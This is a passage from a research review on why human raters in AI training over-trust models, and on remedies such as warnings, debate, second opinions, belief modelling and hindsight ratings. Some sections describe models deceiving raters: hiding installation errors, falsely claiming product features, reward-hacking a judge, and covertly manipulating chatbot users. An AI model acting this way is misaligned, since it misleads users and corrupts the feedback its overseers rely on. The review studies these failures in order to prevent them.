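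Questions with known answers offer a better test, provided that researchers count the right answers people reject as well as the wrong ones they accept. In the worked example from the start of the report, raters accept 90% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones after the model has trained on approval. With equal numbers of each, their verdicts are right 60% of the time. Suppose a warning makes them reject another 15 of every 100 correct answers and another 15 of every 100 wrong ones. The false positive rate falls from 70% to 55%, but raters now accept only 75% of correct answers, so their verdicts are still right 60% of the time. If the warning instead led them to check suspicious details, and they accepted 55% of wrong answers but 88% of correct ones, their verdicts would be right about 67% of the time.

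In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (2025), Puppart and Aru had high-school students solve maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Some students first read a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it properly. They followed the wrong recommendations about as often as the other students and ignored more of the correct ones. The result shows that people can become more sceptical without becoming more accurate, but the text concerned the system's limitations and not any incentive to mislead, so disclosing an incentive might work differently. Other kinds of teaching may also do better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that AI literacy training improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task.

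### Marking the tactic in the answer

A warning may improve accuracy more if it shows people which part of an answer they should question. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built a chat interface called DISARM that points out manipulative tactics during the conversation. They tested it with 488 Americans who asked for advice from a chatbot that secretly steered them towards something harmful, such as risky investments when they asked about managing money.

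About half of the participants used the interface. After the third reply, a notice warned them that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply labeled its pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Users could click on a reply to highlight the relevant phrase, see how the tactic might affect them, and read what hidden goal it served.

Participants' agreement with the belief the chatbot was promoting rose by an average of 15.3 points out of 100 without the interface and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78%. Participants who used the interface also considered the advice more biased and were less inclined to follow it. Since the chatbot was pursuing a harmful goal, a smaller shift was more likely to be an improvement here than in the policy experiments. But Smith and colleagues did not score people's beliefs for accuracy, and an interface that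 repeatedly labels a chatbot manipulative makes it very clear what answer the researchers expect.

Knowing about the manipulation did not make most users confront it. Smith and colleagues classified all 1,927 messages from people who had the interface, including those sent before the first warning. About 40% showed no resistance, about 28% disputed what the chatbot said, and fewer than 5% challenged its motives. This is encouraging for rating because a rater who questions a doubtful claim can improve the rating without thinking about why the model made it.

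The method would be hard to apply to models trained on approval. Smith and colleagues had their chatbot choose a tactic and a hidden goal before it wrote each reply, and the interface took its tags from that plan. An approval-trained model may have no such plan. The researchers also tried to identify the tactics from the text alone. Two of them agreed with each other at only 0.35 to 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI classifier agreed with them at 0.01 to 0.11.

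A developer could still look for features that its reward model has learned to score highly, such as precise statistics or confident summaries, and highlight them in each answer for raters to check. This would be the nearest equivalent to revealing a persuasive chatbot's instructions. None of these experiments tested such a notice, and whether it helped would depend on raters having the time and sources to check the highlighted features.

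Raters would also see the notice hundreds of times. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that people may get used to a disclosure, and a fifth of their participants failed to recall it correctly after one short chat. Smith and colleagues interrupted users only once, partly because people in their pilot interviews found repeated warnings tiresome. Highlighting that changes with every answer might hold a rater's attention longer than a fixed banner, but Smith and colleagues' experiment covered a single session and tested all parts of the interface together.

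## Do raters judge better when they hear the opposing argument?

Raters who are warned about a model's incentive must still work out for themselves what an answer has left out. Another remedy is to give them objections from a second model that gains by pointing out omissions, which they could read before marking the answer. A saver who distrusts a broker can similarly ask a rival what is wrong with the fund. In experiments, human judges have mostly done better after hearing both sides than after hearing a single advocate. However, the single advocate in those experiments defended the wrong answer half the time, which makes one-sided advice look worse than it would from a model that is usually right.

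### When competition can replace scepticism

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied parties who supply verifiable information and found only partial support for the common assumption that competition between them brings out all the relevant facts. A shrewd decision maker who knows what information exists and what each party wants may not need competition, because they treat silence as bad news. Competition generally isn't enough for a naive or poorly informed decision maker, but it can make up for both weaknesses if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

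Suppose a fund has good past returns, but its fees are high and its manager has just left. A broker on commission tells a saver only about the returns. A rival who gains only if the saver rejects the fund will mention the fees and the manager's departure, so the saver learns all three facts without wondering what the broker omitted. Any fact that would change the saver's decision helps one party and hurts the other, so one of them has a reason to reveal it. But if the rival sells funds with equally high fees, neither will mention fees.

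This reasoning depends on facts that nobody can fake and that the saver can understand. In Minozzi and Woon's game, where two senders with private motives could exaggerate freely, communication broke down despite the competition. AI models can invent evidence too. An ordinary comparison between two answers also lacks real opposition. The rater chooses between them, but neither includes criticism of the other, and a mistake that they share goes unmentioned.

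In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed creating that opposition through debate, in which two equally capable models argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense, so although the debaters can lie, each gains by exposing the other's lies. The proposal assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. It also needs debaters who can find the flaw in a wrong answer and a judge who can recognise a sound objection. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that the proposal itself raised the question "will humans understand the debates".

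If the assumptions hold, the judge no longer has to estimate how far training has biased a speaker, but the speakers have to be evenly matched. Suppose a fund will return 4%, a broker forecasts 7% and an equally skilled opponent forecasts 1%. A saver who takes the midpoint without discounting either forecast gets the right answer. If a weaker opponent can only make a case for 3%, the same saver wrongly expects 5%.

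### Second opinions

A simpler remedy is to add an adviser who has no conflict of interest. Cain and colleagues found in the fourth study of their 2011 article that people discount conflicted advice more when they see it beside unconflicted advice. *Conflicted advice and second opinions* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2015) reports that people in that study said they would be much less likely to take the conflicted advice, but this doesn't show whether they reached better answers.

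Sah and Loewenstein measured accuracy as well. In their first experiment, 146 people estimated how many of the 900 dots in a grid were filled. They saw only nine of the dots, but each had an adviser who knew the answer (301) and earned more if the estimate was too high. About two thirds also heard from a second adviser, who had studied the whole grid and earned money only if the estimate was accurate. The estimators knew how their advisers earned money. Estimates were within ten dots of the answer for 48% of the people with two advisers and 29% of those with one.

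Conflicted advisers who knew about the second opinion exaggerated by an average of 173 dots, compared with 105 for those who had no second adviser or didn't know of one. They also said they cared less about helping the estimator. Even with the extra exaggeration, the second opinion helped estimators on balance.

The effect of a second opinion on discounting is less clear. In the first experiment, when the conflicted suggestion was 100 dots higher, estimates were 28 dots higher among people with one adviser and 22 dots higher among people with two. In the second experiment, the figures were 43 and 8. People with a second opinion may therefore do better mainly because they have good advice to follow, even if they discount the bad advice only slightly more.

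A third experiment varied how much the second adviser knew and how much the estimator had to pay for the advice. The less informed advisers saw the grid for only ten seconds.

| Optional second adviser | Conflicted adviser's average exaggeration | Estimators who bought the second opinion | Estimators within ten dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the answer, cost 50 cents | 70 dots | 79% | 80% |
| Knew the answer, cost $3 | 115 dots | 48% | 46% |
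| Saw the grid briefly, cost 50 cents | 142 dots | 53% | 16% |
| Saw the grid briefly, cost $3 | 157 dots | 18% | 9% |

A cheap second opinion from an expert restrained the conflicted adviser and helped the estimator. A second opinion from an uninformed adviser did neither, even though that adviser was as honest as the expert.

These results offer limited guidance for rating. A developer with an honest adviser who knew the right answers could train on that adviser's verdicts and wouldn't need raters. Also, if second opinions were optional, the raters who need them most might not get them. In the second experiment, 71% of estimators paid $2 for a second opinion, but those who trusted the conflicted adviser more were less likely to buy one.

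### Consultants who argue for an assigned side

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one expert argues for one answer. Julian Michael and colleagues introduced this comparison in 2023 and assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Judges who know this should give no weight to which answer the consultant defends, so consultancy can test whether they discount it.

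The arguments may still be informative. Suppose a judge has no idea whether A or B is right, and a consultant is randomly assigned to argue for A. Suppose also that consultants can make a convincing case 90% of the time for right answers and 60% of the time for wrong ones. After hearing a convincing case, the judge should be 60% sure of A (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6)). A judge who forgets that the assignment was random, and assumes the consultant picks the right side 75% of the time, will be 82% sure.

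Michael and colleagues had judges answer questions about a text that only the experts could read. When the experts were people, judges did better after debates than after consultancies. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that many of the errors in the human consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Judges can't recover missing evidence by discounting the consultant's argument, so these errors are stronger evidence for the value of an opponent who can supply it than for incentive neglect.

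In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models of different strengths as the experts. According to *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate. When a consultant is wrong half the time, extra agreement lowers accuracy only if more of it goes to wrong answers than to right ones. The worked example of a model trained on approval has the same pattern. In debates, however, making the models more persuasive improved judges' accuracy.

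That contrast is the best early evidence for debate, but it comes from tasks where the experts could quote a text hidden from the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal point out that debate's advantage weakens when judges can see the text. Some of the gain therefore comes from finding evidence rather than judging it better. A rater who has the relevant document open would benefit less, unless it is too long to read in the time allowed.

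### Choosing a fair comparison

In a debate, unlike a consultancy, the judge hears both sides and the speakers can answer each other. In double consultancy, which Samuel Arnesen and colleagues used in 2024, the judge reads a separate case for each answer but no rebuttals. It was the strongest baseline they tried. If judges do as well with double consultancy as with debate, the benefit comes from hearing both cases, which would take fewer resources to provide.

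In open consultancy, the model chooses which answer to defend. Fabien Roger proposed this baseline in 2024 and argued that researchers should also train the model to make evaluators believe its answer, which makes the setup close to RLHF. Zachary Kenton and colleagues used the term in the same year without requiring this training.

Whether debate appears to help judges can depend on the baseline. Suppose a model picks the right answer 75% of the time, and judges are right 70% of the time after a debate. A judge who always accepts the consultant's answer is right 50% of the time when researchers assign the model's side, and 75% of the time when the model chooses its own side, which is called open consultancy. Debate is therefore 20 points better than deferring to the model in the first case and 5 points worse in the second. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), the later version of their article,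 Recchia and colleagues say they know of no published test with human judges and a leading AI model in which any oversight method beat open consultancy.

Open consultancy is the fairer baseline for a person who wants the right answer, but accuracy alone is a poor measure for training. If the model is right 75% of the time, a judge who accepts everything is also right 75% of the time, yet gives the model the same reward for right and wrong answers. Judges who are right only 70% of the time could provide a far more useful signal if they rejected most of the wrong answers. A good test would let the model choose its side and measure separately how often judges accept right and wrong answers.

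### Debates about COVID-19 claims

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested whether debate helps people who have strong views. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics through Prolific, an online research platform, to judge whether 121 factual claims were true. In half of the 896 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for and against the claim. In the rest, one copy argued for an assigned side that was right about half the time. Both formats lasted three rounds, and judges could question the models.

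| Judges' accuracy, before → after | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about 7 points. The groups differed mainly in their response to consultancy, which made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. Debate's final advantage over consultancy was therefore 15.2 points among mainstream judges but only 4.7 among sceptics. The article gives two p-values for the sceptics' result, 0.2 in the text and below 0.01 in a caption. With about 220 sessions in each format, only the larger value is plausible, so the evidence that sceptics gain more from debate than from consultancy is weak.

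Debate's main benefit was that fewer people abandoned correct answers. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. Debate was not significantly better than consultancy at getting people to give up a wrong answer, at any level of initial confidence.

The consultancy results also show that people discounted a lone advocate poorly. The share of judges who agreed with the consultant's side rose from 62% to 84% when that side was correct and from 39% to 63% when it was incorrect, so consultants won over about as many judges for wrong answers as for right ones. Judges had some ability to tell the difference. Consultants arguing for the truth persuaded 75% of the judges who initially disagreed, and those arguing against it persuaded 51%, which is still a high rate for people giving up a correct answer.

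Whether this counts as incentive neglect depends on what the judges knew about how the consultant's side was assigned. A judge who thought the consultant was an honest expert would have had good reason to follow it, but one who knew its side was random should have been much harder to persuade, unless the arguments were strong.

Judges were also too confident after consultancy, in which they heard only one advocate. Rahman and colleagues scored the judges' stated confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate. After consultancy they scored 0.335, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%.

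The task was closer to rating than the tasks in most advice experiments are. Each participant was paid to judge several claims and had no personal stake in any single verdict. But each session took about 11 minutes, which is a long time for someone paid by the item, and raters don't usually hold strong opinions about the answers they mark.

### When the model is usually right

The experiments by Recchia and colleagues are closer to ordinary use, because the model gave its own answers and was right 75% of the time. Participants knew only that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In the preliminary experiment, 192 people answered four questions each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first guess, questioned GPT-3.5 freely and then revised their answer. Half of them first read arguments the model had written for both possible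 answers.

People who saw both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who did not, but the difference was not statistically significant. Neither group was more accurate than the model alone. In the longer version of the article, people who saw both arguments were more accurate on questions the model got wrong. That analysis was not planned in advance, so the result needs to be replicated, but these questions matter most for the false positive rate.

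Seeing both arguments also made people defer less to the model in general. On average, conversation multiplied the odds they gave its answer by about 5 if they hadn't seen the arguments and by about 3 if they had. Someone who started at 50% would move to 83% without the arguments and to 74% with them. The model was right almost exactly 74% of the time, so people who saw both arguments lowered their trust by about the right amount on average, but not always for the answers that warranted it. Their individual estimates were slightly less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.376 against 0.329 for those who hadn't seen the arguments.

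For the main experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers through Upwork, which also supplied some of Wen and colleagues' evaluators. Each freelancer worked through 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer, researched it online for about 20 minutes and gave a final probability. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research. Freelancers with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, so after hours of research both groups were about as accurate as someone who accepted every answer.

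The guidance came from the model under evaluation, not from an opponent, who would have had a reason to direct participants to the weakest parts of the answer. Experts thought that only 39% of the model's suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. One participant researched every suggestion, found nothing that contradicted the model and concluded that it was correct.

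In both groups, confidence in the model's wrong answers rose after the research. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Some of the rise may be reasonable, because finding no error is evidence that an answer is right. If an answer has a 75% chance of being correct and research would expose 80% of wrong answers, finding no error justifies 94% confidence. If research would expose only 20% of wrong answers, it justifies 79%. Even a perfect reasoner will therefore sometimes become more confident in a wrong answer. The freelancers also moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones.

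The raters probably gave too much weight to finding no errors. Training a model on approval removes the errors that people's usual checks catch, so finding none is weaker evidence that its answer is right than it would be for a model not trained that way. A rater whose confidence rises equally in both cases neglects the model's incentive to win approval, even after a careful search.

### Arguments that are too long to check

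Having an opponent doesn't help if neither the opponent nor the judge can find the mistake. Suppose a model defends a wrong answer with a 100-step argument in which one step is false, and the judge has time to check only one step. An opponent who knows which step is false can point the judge to it, but one who knows only that the conclusion is wrong has to pick a step at random and has a 1% chance of exposing the error. Insisting that there must be a mistake somewhere won't help much, since a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument.

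Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem, and it challenges the assumption that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. The problem is most serious when a model can produce a misleading argument without being able to identify the flaw in it. Theorists have proposed forms of debate that would reduce the risk, but these require more of the debaters and the judge than exchanging arguments and listening to them.

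Checking a few claims can even make a judge less accurate. A debater with a weak case can fill it with true but irrelevant statements. Either side can find such statements, so confirming one shouldn't change the judge's belief, but it may make the judge trust the speaker more. Recchia and colleagues suspect that something similar happened to their freelancers, who may have become more confident in an answer whenever they found support for any claim in it. A judge can also check a slightly overstated version of a sound claim, find no support for it and mark down the honest side.

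A rater with time for only one check should therefore choose a claim on which the answer depends. Opponents can help by agreeing on which claim that is. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution* proposes replacing the contest with a form of mediation, in which the models work together to resolve their disagreement. The proposal assumes that truth is the most efficient route to agreement. But models trained on the same raters' approval might also agree on an answer that raters like, and Milgrom and Roberts' argument does not rule this out when the speakers' interests coincide.

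### Human and AI judges in 2026

Debates between more capable models have modestly helped human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated unfamiliar scientific topics, such as the risks of "mirror life". Each copy made three statements of up to 100 words. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised accuracy significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy in a separate consultancy group fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

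This is weaker evidence for debate than it appears. The debate group happened to start well below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. Going by the percentages, the groups had about 92 and 80 people, and chance could easily explain the 9-point gap between their final scores. In a group that small, 57.6% is also not clearly better than a coin toss. The result fits Rahman and colleagues' finding but adds only a little to it.

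Carro and colleagues also combined the verdicts of several judges who had each read a debate. When votes were weighted by confidence, the combined verdicts were right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8% before the debates. Letting judges discuss the debates didn't improve accuracy further. Developers may therefore make better use of raters' time by collecting independent verdicts than by arranging discussions.

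Elasky and colleagues used AI judges to compare debate with open consultancy. In both, a model solved a programming or logic problem and defended its solution. In debate, a critic could also agree or disagree with it. Debate helped in three of the five pairings of models. In those three, the rate at which the judge accepted wrong solutions was 7 to 10 percentage points lower than in consultancy, and the judge rejected correct solutions about as often.

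In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions. The judges also tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. With only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues can't tell which problem mattered more. People might make the same mistake by weighing a critique against the answer as a second opinion, when it is mainly useful for showing them where to check for errors.

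Rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave most of the benefit. That would suit rating work, since raters might not have time for a full debate on each item. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier studies in which critiques written by models helped people find flaws in summaries and code. But the critiques sometimes described problems that didn't exist, so raters would have to check them as well as the answers.

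### When the critic wants to win too

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems to satisfy a weaker AI judge. Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticise solutions, and the critic's reward was the share of the judge's votes that the solver lost. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. With debate, the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up as training continued, compared with peaks of 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained it on the correct answers.

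This happened only when the critic had a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long critiques. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players. Limits of up to 150 words worked, but they stopped the critic from fully explaining complicated objections.

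No human judged these solutions, but people have biases that a critic could exploit in the same way. Raters favour assertive answers and heavy formatting, so a critic trained on their verdicts might learn to make confident, neatly formatted objections to correct answers. Raters would then reject more correct answers, an error that the false positive rate doesn't capture. They would also need to discount the critic's objections because of its incentive, and they could easily forget to, since the critic is there to make them suspicious of the answer.

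## Can training be protected without changing how raters judge?

Warnings and opposing arguments are meant to improve raters' judgement. A developer could instead accept that raters will stay too trusting, and change how it collects or uses their ratings. Similarly, an investment firm whose clients overrate cheerful brokers could pay brokers for their clients' returns instead of their clients' satisfaction. Researchers have tested some of these changes with people, some only with simulated raters, and others not at all.

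### Scoring what the rater believes happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses raters who can't see everything a model did, and so score what they believe happened. In one example, a model installs graphics drivers on a user's computer and may then try to install a second package, CUDA. It can also add a command that suppresses error messages. The rater sees only the log. The table shows what each outcome is worth to the rater, with a one-point penalty for hiding a failure.

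| What the model did | What the log shows | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Installed the drivers and stopped | Drivers | 1 |
| Installed CUDA too, with or without suppressing errors | Drivers and CUDA | 11 |
| Failed to install CUDA and showed the error | Drivers and an error | −4 |
| Failed to install CUDA and hid the error | Drivers | −5 |

A log that mentions only the drivers could mean that the model stopped there or that it hid a failure. A rater who thinks these equally likely values the log at −2, the average of 1 and −5. A visible failure scores −4, so hiding it gains the model 2 points even though it leaves the rater 1 point worse off. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, a model that shows its errors is worth 3.5 points on average, and the rater values it correctly. A model that hides them is worth 3.0, but the rater values it at 4.5, so training favours it.

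Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A model's behaviour counts as deceptive inflation if it looks better to raters than the best available behaviour does and makes them overestimate its results by more. The definition doesn't require an intent to deceive. In the example, the rater overestimates the error-hiding model by 1.5 points on average and the open one not at all.

Hiding errors remains advantageous unless the rater is more than 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. (The general threshold is 5/(5 + r), where r is the penalty for hiding.) Once training has produced a model that always tries the installation and hides its errors, a silent log always conceals a failure, so the rater should be 100% sure. A rater who could have worked this out but stays at 50% is neglecting the incentive. Lang and colleagues show that a perfect reasoner who knew exactly how the model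 behaved would value it correctly on average, though they call this case unrealistic.

Raters can be too suspicious. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, so the model should stop after installing the drivers. A rater who is 90% sure that silence conceals a failure values the log from stopping at −4.4. Trying the installation openly is worth only −2.5 on average, but it looks better than stopping, so training favours it. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, in which a model's behaviour has less real value than the best behaviour but raters underestimate it less. They prove that if the same events always produce the same log, any behaviour that looks best to raters but isn't must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

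### Working back to the true reward

Ordinary RLHF treats a score of −2 as the value of whatever the model did. An algorithm given the rater's beliefs can treat the score as an average over two possible outcomes, and combine many such averages to work out what each outcome is worth. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated rater in four versions of two installation tasks. Ordinary training did not produce the best behaviour in any of the four. Training that accounted for the rater's beliefs produced it in three, although the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck.

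Whether a learner infers the right reward can depend on luck, because more than one reward may fit the same ratings. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the model suppressed errors, so the ratings depend only on the average value of the two kinds of success. If the rater thinks both are equally likely, the ratings are the same whether each is worth 11 points, or success with suppression is worth 31 and success without it −9. A learner that settled on the second pair of values would suppress errors, even with a perfect model of the rater's beliefs.

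In the other task, a successful installation normally leaves no message, so the rater can't distinguish it from no attempt. Here the learner can work out from other logs what stopping is worth, then remove that value from the average to find what a silent success is worth.

If G lists the true value of every sequence of events and the matrix B holds the rater's beliefs about what each log means, the ratings determine only the product BG, up to a constant. In general, the true values remain ambiguous if a reward function could produce another list of values, G′, for which BG′ = 0. Adding G′ to G would then change what the model should do without changing any rating.

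*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) makes the approach more realistic. Nobody assigns a probability to every possible sequence of events on a computer, so the paper describes people's beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. In a 2017 experiment, people watching a video of a simulated hand sometimes thought it had grasped the ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. A learning algorithm that accounted for this mistake could attribute their approval to grasping, and reward actual grasping instead of the appearance of it.

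When the things raters see are described by their features, the ambiguity about what raters value disappears if their beliefs about those features vary enough to span every combination that can occur. Incentive neglect could prevent that variation. If raters believed that every confident answer was correct and every hesitant one wrong, it would be impossible to tell from their ratings whether they valued confidence or correctness.

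### What a model of incentive neglect would need

To apply this method to incentive neglect, a developer would have to measure what raters believe about the answers they see. In the earlier worked example, a convincing answer has a 0.56 probability of being correct after training, but a rater who ignores the training believes the probability is 0.67. If the answers varied enough, a learner given these beliefs could estimate how much raters value correctness itself.

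The learner would still need a way to determine which convincing answers were correct. In the installation example, it can observe the computer's state, which differs even when the log the rater sees does not. Factual answers often come with no such record. Belief modelling is therefore better suited to failures that a developer can look up, such as the failed bookings in Williams and colleagues' simulation, than to questions whose answers nobody involved knows.

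Raters' beliefs can also change. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred. Learning about a model's training might change ratings in the same way, and each round of training changes how accurate an old belief is. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs lead to small errors in the inferred reward, but only when no ambiguity remains. A developer would therefore need to keep measuring raters' beliefs separately for each feature that training might exploit, such as confident tone or precise statistics.

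Lang and Forré suggest a way to reduce this work. The learner doesn't need the exact belief model if it has one flexible enough to represent every reward and set of ratings that the true model allows. They propose building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI system, which may already contain the features people use to think. This proposal is still theoretical, and the human study of changed beliefs didn't test whether a learner could correct for them.

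### Subtracting credit for length and style

A simpler method removes the credit that certain features usually earn, without accounting for raters' beliefs. Chatbot Arena's operators have published rankings of this kind since 2024. They fit the Bradley–Terry formula to users' votes as before, but add terms for differences in length and in formatting such as headings, lists and bold text.

Suppose model X beats model Y in 60% of votes, a lead of 0.41 points. If X's replies are longer by an amount that usually adds 0.30 points, the corrected lead is 0.11 points. X would win about 53% of votes if both models' replies were equally long.

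The votes come from real people, but the correction adjusts the ranking of finished models, so it doesn't test what would happen in training. A developer could add the same terms to a reward model. The correction might then remove credit that some answers deserve, since an answer may be longer because it includes a useful explanation. It also covers only the features someone has thought to count, so a model trained on a reward corrected for length and lists could still learn to invent statistics.

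### Rating after the consequences

Raters wouldn't have to predict whether advice is good if they saw its results first. Liang, Hu and colleagues tested this with shopping advice in *RLHS* (2025). Customers needed a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot could see which products had it. Buying nothing scored 0, buying an unsuitable product scored −1, and buying a suitable one scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable option.

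Simulated raters supplied the training feedback. When they rated the chatbot straight after the conversation, their satisfaction rose during training while customers' real outcomes got worse. The chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. The alternative, hindsight simulation, used a language model to simulate the customer's decision and its outcome, which the rater saw before giving feedback. Chatbots trained this way learned to say when no product met the customer's needs.

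Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people recruited online. Participants rated the chatbot after making a decision, and again after buyers learned whether their product met the requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product.

| Average result with human participants | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
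| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with both chatbots at first, so their immediate ratings didn't show which one had misled them. Satisfaction with the chatbot trained on immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with the value of the decision. This suggests that hindsight can protect training even if people never learn to be suspicious. It doesn't establish incentive neglect, because participants didn't know how either chatbot had been trained.

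The method works because the simulator's predictions don't depend on the chatbot's claims. If the chatbot describes an ordinary television as 8K, the rater may believe it, but the simulated customer still gets an ordinary one. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator helps, since the chatbot has no incentive to distort a prediction it can't influence by what it says. But training could still teach the chatbot to exploit the simulator's consistent mistakes. If the simulator wrongly predicted that cheap televisions last for twenty years, recommending them would earn high ratings.

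Rating work is also seldom this easy to simulate. The shopping task had a table of true product features, but there may be no known outcome to show someone rating an answer about tax law. Some harms leave no visible consequence. In the human study, people who bought nothing learned nothing more, so they couldn't use their second rating to penalise a chatbot for talking them out of a good purchase.

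### Helping raters find errors

Other designs keep the usual ratings but help raters find mistakes. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues showed human labellers critiques written by a model. Labellers with this help reported more flaws of every severity and gave answers lower ratings, without taking appreciably longer. Lower ratings aren't necessarily more accurate, but most of the flaws that assisted labellers reported drew on a model's critique.

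*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes models that OpenAI trained to criticise code. The critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, and they found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer that didn't exist.

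Google DeepMind researchers have studied which kinds of help raters can use without deferring to the assistant. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for their majority vote.

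People still did better than the AI fact-checker on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, with 71.3% accuracy compared with 60.5%. Using people's verdicts on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The team then tried nine kinds of assistance on the harder sentences. Only one significantly improved raters' accuracy: showing them the AI's search results and selected quotations but not its reasoning or verdict. This raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's hidden verdict was right, and made little difference when it was wrong (64.0%, against 61.5% without help). Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but made raters significantly less accurate when it was wrong. Combining the AI's confident verdicts with those of raters who had seen only the evidence brought overall accuracy to 91.3%.

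The benefit didn't last. In a later round, the same pool of raters had become more practised, and unaided individuals were right 82.7% of the time across all sentences. The evidence no longer helped them on the difficult sentences, and showing them the full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A developer would therefore have to keep testing its assistance as raters gained experience.

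Newer results are less encouraging. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 safety-related questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Committees of three people were right 62.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. The committees and Claude made different mistakes, so choosing the correct answer whenever either gave it would have raised accuracy to 78.0%.

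The researchers tried two forms of help, adapted from earlier work. Some raters saw three candidate answers in random order, each with a short rationale. Others worked through smaller questions, many of which the AI had already answered.

| Committee accuracy | All questions | Questions the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 62.5% | about 36% |
| Three candidate answers | 61.7% | 20.6% |
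| Smaller questions | 64.5% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but raters corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. The missed errors matter more for training, because training spreads the errors that raters accept. On some tasks, when the AI's preferred candidate was wrong and another candidate was right, raters chose the right one only 11 to 16% of the time. However, Shi and colleagues caution that the assistance may not have caused the differences between groups. On some factual questions, the assistants also lacked the search tools that the AI in the comparison could use.

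Choosing between people's and the AI's answers didn't solve the problem either. Across 260 combinations of task, model and confidence measure, even the best rule for each was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Jain and colleagues' method depended on their fact-checker's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy. Such rules also tend to keep people from checking answers that are confident and wrong, which may be the ones that most need it. Some researchers propose using lie detectors to choose which answers careful labellers should check, but the detectors can fail on answers unlike those they were trained on.

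### Assistants with the same incentive

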